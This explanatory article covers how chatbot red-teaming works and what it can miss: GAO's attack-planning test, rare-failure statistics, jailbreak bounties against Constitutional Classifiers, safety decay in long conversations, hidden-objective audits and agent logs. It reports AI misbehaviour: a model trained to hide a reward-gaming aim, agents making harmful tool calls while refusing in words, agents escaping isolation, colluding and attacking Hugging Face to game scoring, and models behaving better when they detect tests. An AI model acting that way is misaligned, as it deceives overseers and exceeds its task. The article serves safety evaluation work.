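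The results also depend on the kind of account. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it moderates accounts differently and that it considered the paid American accounts used in the test lower risk than free or foreign ones. Someone with a free account might face stronger safeguards. This narrows the finding somewhat, but paying for an account isn't much of an obstacle to a person planning a serious crime.

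### OpenAI's replay

Several companies pointed out that GAO had tested older models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the time GAO published, and that a spokesperson said the company had made considerable safety improvements since the test. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved.

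OpenAI offered some evidence for this. It reviewed 325 responses from the test and replayed the requests behind them on GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, although GAO's report contains no independent check of the result. According to FedScoop, OpenAI also said that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and that Astra refused the prompts behind them.

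If those three responses were among the 325, OpenAI judged fewer than 1% of them to be failures. But OpenAI was judging its own product under its own policies, and GAO was asking a different question. A reply can comply with a policy about single answers and still supply a useful piece of a plan, so an outside judge who read the whole conversation might count more than three failures.

The three refusals are encouraging but weak evidence. If OpenAI sent each prompt once, three refusals out of three would be compatible with a failure probability as high as 56%, even if we generously assume the prompts were equally hard to resist. OpenAI could easily have sent each prompt a hundred times, which would have been much more informative.

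A larger problem is that the investigators wrote those messages for a different model. They changed their approach when a chatbot refused, and they would presumably have done the same with Astra. The replay therefore tests whether the old messages still work, which matters because other people may copy them. To find out whether Astra is harder to misuse, someone would have to give investigators of similar skill another 12 hours with it, ideally more than once.

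### Would the plans have worked, and did the chatbots help?

GAO did much more than most red-teamers to find out whether the failure mattered outside the test. Its investigators checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. They concluded that the plans were largely viable, although some of the maps were wrong and some replies overlooked physical obstacles. For safety, they changed some of the checks and left some instructions untested. According to IBTimes UK, GAO stressed that it had assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

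OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. According to MeriTalk, the investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and said that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. That reply addresses whether ChatGPT contributed anything dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of a plan would remain without the investigators' contributions. A less experienced person might have missed a mistake or failed to ask the right next question.

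Anthropic's strongest objection was that GAO had no baseline. Without knowing what the investigators could have done with an ordinary search engine, nobody can calculate the chatbots' "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using them. GAO agreed that a comparison of this kind would have value, but replied that it hadn't set out to measure how much faster chatbots make the planning.

That answer would be fair, but GAO goes beyond it. Its summary page also states that the information wasn't new and that the chatbots had assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The test timed only the work done with chatbots, so it doesn't support the comparison. The claim is plausible, since chatbots are good at collecting and organising scattered information, but it remains a guess until someone times people doing the same work without a chatbot.

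The missing baseline also limits what politicians can conclude from the results. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress a major AI-assisted attack was a matter of "when – not if". The test supports her if she means that chatbots on the market would give such help. It can't be used to predict an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how many of them lack only the information, and how often the police stop them.

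A proper comparison would give the same task to two groups of people with similar backgrounds, one with a chatbot and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. The drawback is that dozens of people would spend their days planning attacks. Researchers could avoid this by choosing a harmless task that needs similar skills. But they would then have to show that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, and the harmless task would not trigger the chatbots' safeguards.

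## How rare a failure can a person find by typing?

The shoe shop's chatbot promised a refund in 3 of 20 replays, so its tester had plenty of failures to study. Rarer failures are much harder to find. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice about blisters in one in 10,000 replies, a tester could chat with it for days without seeing it.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose every reply has the same failure probability, p, and the replies are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. A single reply is harmless with probability 1 − p. Two replies are both harmless with probability (1 − p)², and n replies are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the tester sees at least one failure, so the chance of that is

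1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, a tester who reads 200 replies has a chance of 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, of seeing at least one failure. For a 95% chance, the tester must read enough replies that 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000. At 144 turns an hour, which is only possible if the chatbot answers quickly, that would take more than 200 hours.

At a million uses a day, the public gets through 30,000 replies in about 43 minutes.

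| Failure probability | Chance of seeing it in 200 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | about 3 million | 1 |

Somebody who reads 200 replies will usually find a failure that happens once in 100 replies but miss one that happens once in 1,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent after release.

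### What a session without failures rules out

Now suppose the tester reads 200 replies and none of them fails. She can't conclude that p is zero, but she can rule out values of p that would make such a clean session very unlikely. If she sets the limit at 5%, the largest value she has to keep is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean replies, failure rates up to about 3/200, or 1.5%, remain possible.

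The shop's manager can rule out a failure rate of one reply in twenty, but not one in a hundred. At a million uses a day, a rate of 1.5%, the upper limit, would mean 15,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 replies without a failure.

The rule also assumes that she recognises every failure. If she skims and misses half of them, her 200 replies count as only 100, and the limit rises to 3%.

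Replies from one conversation, like replays of one transcript, aren't separate pieces of evidence. If the 200 replies came from ten conversations, the cautious approach is to count them as ten, in which case about a quarter of all conversations could still contain a failure.

### Two replies at every turn

Some interfaces, like the one in Anthropic's 2022 study, show the tester two replies at every turn. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². When p is small, this is close to 2p, so the second reply almost doubles the chance. For the failure that happens once in 10,000 replies, the chance of seeing it within 200 turns rises from about 2% to about 4%.

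The gain from a second reply is smaller for common failures. If half of all replies fail, a second reply raises the chance of seeing a failure from 50% to 75%. If nine in ten fail, the chance rises only from 90% to 99%.

A second reply to the same message also adds little if the two tend to fail together. At a temperature near zero, they will be almost identical. If the model always fails on certain messages and never on others, the second reply adds nothing. Reading it takes time that the tester could have used to send another message.

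### New replies and new messages

When a tester regenerates a response, only the random sampling changes, but writing a new message also changes the input, which may make the model much more or much less likely to fail.

Suppose two chatbots each fail in one reply out of 10,000, averaged over all the messages customers send. Chatbot A has the same small chance of failing on every message. Chatbot B always fails on one message in 10,000 and never on the rest. If a tester picks a customer's message at random and regenerates the reply until she has 200, she has about a 2% chance of seeing A fail. Her chance of seeing B fail is only 0.01%, because she would have to pick a message that triggers the failure. If she instead picks 200 different messages at random and reads one reply to each, her chance is about 2% with either chatbot.

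Most real chatbots are probably somewhere between these extremes. A tester looking for an unknown failure should therefore prefer new messages. Regenerating becomes useful once she has found a suspicious message, like the last one in her refund conversation.

Trying new messages has limits too, because one person won't think of everything that thousands of customers write. If a failure appears only under conditions she never sets up, she won't find it, however many replies she reads.

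### Searching instead of sampling

Skilled testers often find rare failures in an afternoon, even though the table above makes this look impossible. They do this by looking for situations where the failure probability is much higher than average, rather than picking messages at random.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 says that her size has sold out, and the shop's chatbot promises a refund to one in ten of those customers. The failure then happens once in 10,000 conversations. Someone who replays randomly chosen conversations would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who suspects that the chatbot is unreliable about sold-out sizes needs only 29 conversations on that subject for the same chance. The chatbot's replies can also prompt that suspicion, as they did when she noticed the word "usually".

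Her 10% success rate, like the 15% from her replays, applies only to the situation she set up, and she can't learn from the chat window what share of customers end up in it. If one in five customers said that their size had sold out, the same 10% would mean one failure in 50 conversations, 200 times as many.

That share hardly matters for someone who wants to misuse the chatbot. A customer who has read online that sold-out sizes get refunds will mention one on purpose, so the tester's 10% is a better estimate of his chances than 1 in 10,000. How rare a failure is therefore depends on whether people run into it by accident or look for it.

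A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If a tester sends 200 cleverly chosen messages and finds no failures, she has probably learned more than she would from 200 random ones. But she can't use the rule of three to report an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate for customers, because her messages weren't a random sample of what customers write.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

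In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from a test too small to contain any.

The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model fails when given that query. A query is an input to the model, such as one message. An ordinary test collects one reply and records a pass or a fail, so two queries can both pass even if one has a failure probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Measuring their elicitation probabilities reveals this difference.

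The next step is to keep only the largest values, because a few queries often account for most of the risk. In a test with 1,000 queries, the largest elicitation probability roughly estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth largest roughly estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. A developer expecting 100,000 queries needs to know the level that one query in 100,000 reaches, but the test probably contains no such query.

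To estimate it, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of only three patterns. The researchers argue that elicitation probabilities should follow the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

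The score rises as p rises. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the score that one query in n reaches rises linearly with ln n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of queries they expect after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose the shoe shop finds that one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, while the number of messages grew tenfold. On the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

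| One message in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

The shop would therefore expect the worst of a million messages to cause a failure about one time in twenty, even though no message in its test caused a failure more than about one time in a thousand.

Researchers can also use the same line to forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of n different queries gets one reply. This risk equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the detection formula with a separate failure probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

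### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated 100 to 1,000 of the queries as the test and tens of thousands of others as the deployment, so they could compare the forecast for the worst query with the real value.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the real value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values instead of the ten largest. This advantage is important because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

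Some forecasts must have been very far off, because the average error was 1.7 on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors could mean confusing one tiny risk with another. But a developer trying to determine whether a failure will occur once a year or several times a day would need more accurate forecasts.

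Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any replies. This method is quick but misses other wordings of the same information. In a more realistic test, they generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that indicated a failure. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would cause a failure in more than half of its replies. The test needed at least a million replies, and a person completing 144 turns an hour would take about 7,000 hours to collect a million.

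The researchers also forecast whether some system prompt would make a model choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to choose whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap attacking model or an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, only a little better than the 54% from always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

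### What the forecasts assume

The test queries have to come from the same source as the queries after release. Jones and colleagues suggest using past conversations or a small trial with real users, but people may start using a model differently once they learn what it can do. The method also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

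For interactive red-teaming, the most important assumption behind the forecasts is that attackers don't adapt. The queries in the misuse experiments came from a fixed source, and nobody rewrote them after reading the replies. A person testing a model through chat can revise each query based on the last reply, so the forecasts can't give the chance that a determined tester will succeed. They are better suited to failures that ordinary users meet by accident.

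Jones and colleagues acknowledge that searching directly for failures has the opposite weakness. A search can find failures too rare to occur in normal use, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs. Developers who have the resources should use both methods.

### Successors in 2026

Several papers have since tried to make the measurements more efficient or the forecasts better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's chance of causing harm more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory in a similar way. Its test used 7,725 queries (309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each), with 30% for making the forecast and 70% for checking it. The forecasts were reliable, but this test is easier than forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, because the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first and a random split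 would put paraphrases of the same request in both.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events and suggests that these estimates could improve the inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Better inputs would help because the ten largest values determine the whole line, and an error in one of them grows as the line extends further.

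*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and trains the AI system so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. It repeatedly splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a larger set that stands in for deployment. An agent that fails predictably may still fail too often, but its developer would have a better idea of the risk before releasing it.

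Large companies have not solved this problem either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI estimates how often a model misbehaves by simulating its deployment, and that the simulation loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Anthropic's bounty programme

Forecasts cover only people who don't adapt, so the best evidence about those who do comes from paying many of them to search for failures and recording how long they take. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what content to allow or block.

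*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which testers tried to get past a prototype with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. The researchers chose this goal because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part. These testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more.

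The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with the hours the testers reported.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report answered more than five, and the best tester answered six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so the choice of questions had a large effect on the result.

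Most of the successful strategies in the best reports exploited the grading. Some testers softened the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points for loosely related detail. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a bug in the surrounding software had let text through after the filter flagged it. A test of the filter alone would have missed this bug.

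The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. A filter that strict is hard to get past, but few customers would tolerate it, so the result was weak evidence about any filter Anthropic could sell.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the research, reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours. It also reports that 339 people got past the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who tried but never got past it.

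Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas with a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

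### How to read thousands of hours without a success

If each hour of testing had the same independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three, the bounty programme's 4,720 hours without one are consistent with a rate of up to about one every 1,600 hours. The public demonstration then produced one in about 3,700 hours. The two results are compatible, since at the public's rate the bounty testers would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none.

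This calculation makes the test look stronger than it is, because hours of searching aren't like independent replies. People learn from failed attempts and build on what worked. If the four successful participants had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been less than 1%. A late cluster isn't surprising, since they had to work through eight questions and Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day. But an hour on the sixth day was still more productive than an hour on the first, and a test that stopped after five days would have misleadingly recorded no successes.

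The hours are better evidence of how much effort an attack takes. Scale AI's human testers needed about 15 minutes for a successful attack on several research defences, although they had to get only one answer. Keeping hundreds of motivated people from finding a universal jailbreak for five days is a real improvement on that. The extra effort should discourage casual attackers, but it protects much less well once someone has succeeded, because everyone else can copy the method until the company notices and blocks it.

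The definition of success matters as much as the hours spent. Willison wrote that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' choice makes sense if the danger is an amateur who needs help with every step. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

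That model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and it is not very reassuring if the attacker is an expert who is missing only one step. For that person, the nine reports with answers to more than six questions matter more than the lack of one with answers to ten. "No universal jailbreak" is a fair summary of the test, but it doesn't mean there were no dangerous answers.

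### Later versions

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several newer designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the separate checks on input and output with a classifier that evaluates both together, then reduced the computation required by using a simple check to select conversations for closer examination. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards.

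| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Input and output read together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final version | about 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Reporting the results this way is better than saying only that nobody succeeded, because it includes partial successes and the number of attempts. The final version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a company could realistically use it.

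The counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards before testing the two-stage version. The newer designs are probably harder to break, but most of the evidence for ranking the final version first comes from a single vulnerability.

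Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, but other people might still find one, as happened with the two-stage version. In the bounty programme's half a million attempts on that version, no single attack got answers to all the questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools.

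Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a research summary for a general audience, reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version of the system. It also says no AI system on the market has perfect defences.

The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks also mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and others had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for its cyber capabilities. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported way around the safeguards. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access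 for everyone.

Anthropic called the reported method narrow and said a demonstration had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's side of the dispute, and the government had given it only verbal evidence. But Anthropic had warned at the launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

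The reported method therefore didn't contradict the test result, which covered only universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. Customers had gone without the model for almost three weeks, apparently because of a kind of failure that the thousands of hours of testing hadn't ruled out.

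## Which failures does a chat window not show?

A common failure may never appear in a chat session that lacks the condition that triggers it. Suppose a shoe shop's chatbot gives in to half of the customers who keep complaining in the same conversation for a week. A tester who opens a new conversation for every attempt won't see this. She has to keep complaining in one conversation for days, as those customers do.

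### Long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in over 169 countries. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft thought very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft's specialists had already probed Bing during development, but the post presents the problem with long chats as something the company learned from public use. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns, which prevented long sessions but didn't fix the model.

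Later chatbots had the same problem. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first says they intend to die, then give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

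One likely reason is that the model adapts to patterns in the conversation so far, including anything it has already conceded. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this effect by having the same language model play both the assistant and a user who never gives up. The user opened with one of two requests, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or about building a weapon. A separate program judged whether each reply was safe.

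| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each drop had happened by the sixth reply. A live tester can easily reach a sixth turn, so a chat window would show more of this failure than the length of the conversations suggests. The later figures are hard to interpret because the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply. By the 51st reply, many models were continuing something they had already agreed to do. The experiment used only two requests and one judge, so it demonstrates the failure but doesn't estimate how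 often current chatbots fail.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) used chat histories supplied by eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed each history up to one of the user's messages and had another model write the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised this to 41.1%. A tester completing 60 turns an hour would need almost three hours to produce that many messages and would have to stay in character throughout.

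Most of the earlier replies in the replays came from GPT-4o, and a newer model's own replies might have kept the conversation from reaching the same point. The judge, another language model, matched human labels only about 78% of the time. But the 11-point rise came from real people's messages, so it is more relevant to ordinary users than a simulated attacker's success.

Longer conversations can make some models do worse and others do better. In *AI Psychosis in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models none, part or all of a conversation in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse when given more of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, and often used the established relationship to make the correction easier to accept.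 A short test would have made the first three look safer than they were and missed the improvement in the other two.

A failure can take weeks to become clear, even in a conversation with few messages. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one a day, simulating a user who slid from odd experiences into psychotic beliefs. Five models began describing the situation in clinical terms within two weeks, six did so only on day 21 or later, and four never did. A tester who stopped after 20 days couldn't have told the six from the four on this measure. However, the messages grew more alarming over the month, so the delay may have had more to do with their content than with the length of the conversation. Each model also had only one conversation.

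Some risks become visible only across separate conversations, such as when a user shows signs of harmful intent in one chat and makes an innocent-looking request in the next. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT can now keep brief notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later chats. The company reports that safe replies in such cases rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

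Simulated or replayed conversations are the practical way to find these failures, since they don't require a human tester to stay attentive through a hundred messages. The simulated user has to be believable, though. *SimAI* (2026), which builds artificial vulnerable users from psychological models, recommends comparing the results with those from experts playing the same role and, where ethical, with real conversations.

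### Hidden aims

A model could also pursue an aim that it doesn't reveal when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have such an aim, then had teams of researchers look for it.

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others it had only read about. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing. A person chatting with it might notice chocolate in a strange place, but would have little reason to connect this with an odd habit in the code it wrote and conclude that both served one purpose.

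Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send messages through an API and didn't find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret.

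The result fits the idea that conversation isn't enough, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The teams' members also differed in skill. Because the three successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, their success doesn't show which of these a future investigator would need.

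The planted aim was probably easier to find in the training data than one that developed by accident would be. The researchers had created it with documents that described the flaws outright, so a search could turn up the explanation, whereas an accidental aim might not appear in any document. The experiment is good evidence that people with enough access can find a hidden aim, but much weaker evidence that they need that access.

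The shoe shop's tester probably can't rule out a hidden aim herself, because she doesn't have the training data or the model's internals. The company that made the model has both, and the shop can ask whether anyone independent has examined them.

### Actions

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task. It may do something wrong while its replies look fine. If the shoe shop connects its chatbot to the payment system, the chatbot could tell a customer that it can't give refunds and send her the money anyway. A tester reading only the chat would see the refusal and record a pass.

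Models trained with current methods to refuse harmful requests can refuse one in chat but act on it when they have tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version of each for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools. The tools could, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. Under ordinary prompting, models used a tool unsafely on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-70B, which had the best refusal rate in chat, acted unsafely on 23% of the requests it had refused.

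The tool versions also explicitly mentioned the tools, and this difference in wording may explain some of the gap. All five models had public parameters and several were small, so the percentages may not apply to the best commercial agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless found a change in the same direction. Models refused less when tools were available, and even less when told to act.

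A model's words and actions can conflict within one turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studied models that could look up information with a tool. In 33.6% of the cases where a model made a harmful tool call, it then refused the request in words. A chat window showing only the text would have shown the refusal but not the harmful call.

A much larger example occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face,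 a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An ordinary chat session has no impossible hacking task, no network and no other agents to cooperate with. A tester could have asked one of these models whether it would break into another company's systems, but a firm "no" would have been very weak evidence of what it would do in the agents' situation.

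Action logs showed what had happened, but imperfectly. METR had roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised commands, though only on a small scale.

Developers should therefore keep a record that the agent can't change. The shoe shop can compare its chatbot's transcripts with the refunds listed by its bank. The shop should also test with a copy of the payment system that moves no real money, because a tester who worries about giving away the shop's money will avoid the requests she ought to try.

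### The product people use

The model in the test may not be the product that customers get. ChatGPT, for instance, has filters that block some replies, with stronger protection for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI also sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a user planning to harm others, and those reviewers can ban the account. A tester who uses the same model through an API may encounter none of these safeguards. She could report a failure that ChatGPT would have stopped, or miss one caused by the product itself, such as a filter that underestimates how serious a message is.

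The mismatch can also make a product look safer than it is. If the tester finds that ChatGPT responds well to a user in distress, the notes from earlier chats may have helped. The shoe shop's chatbot could run on the same model without those notes, so her result would be weak evidence of how that chatbot would respond.

Model names also don't reliably identify which version was tested. Nicholls and colleagues tested the GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024, which differed from the highly sycophantic version of 2025. Someone who knows only that "GPT-4o" did badly in a test can't tell which of these it was. The researchers also warn that companies sometimes make small updates without announcing them and that an API may have different settings from the consumer product.

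*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API replies with those in consumer chat interfaces, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. It notes that researchers almost never use the consumer interfaces for testing. This is probably largely because software can send thousands of prompts through an API, but that convenience is a poor reason to assume that API results carry over to chat interfaces.

Tests in the finished product should use the kinds of account its users have, including teenagers' accounts if the developer wants to protect teenagers. These tests will still miss some failures, because companies change their products and customers use them in ways nobody planned. Monitoring after release can find those failures, as Bing's limited preview did within a week. But real people encounter them first, so monitoring is a bad way to look for dangerous ones.

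### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave differently when they do. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When an automated auditor tested the model, it objected to the test or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When researchers weakened internal features connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

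With those features weakened, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good behaviour wasn't necessarily an act. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test might remind the model of its principles. If so, the tests still overestimated how well it would behave without that reminder.

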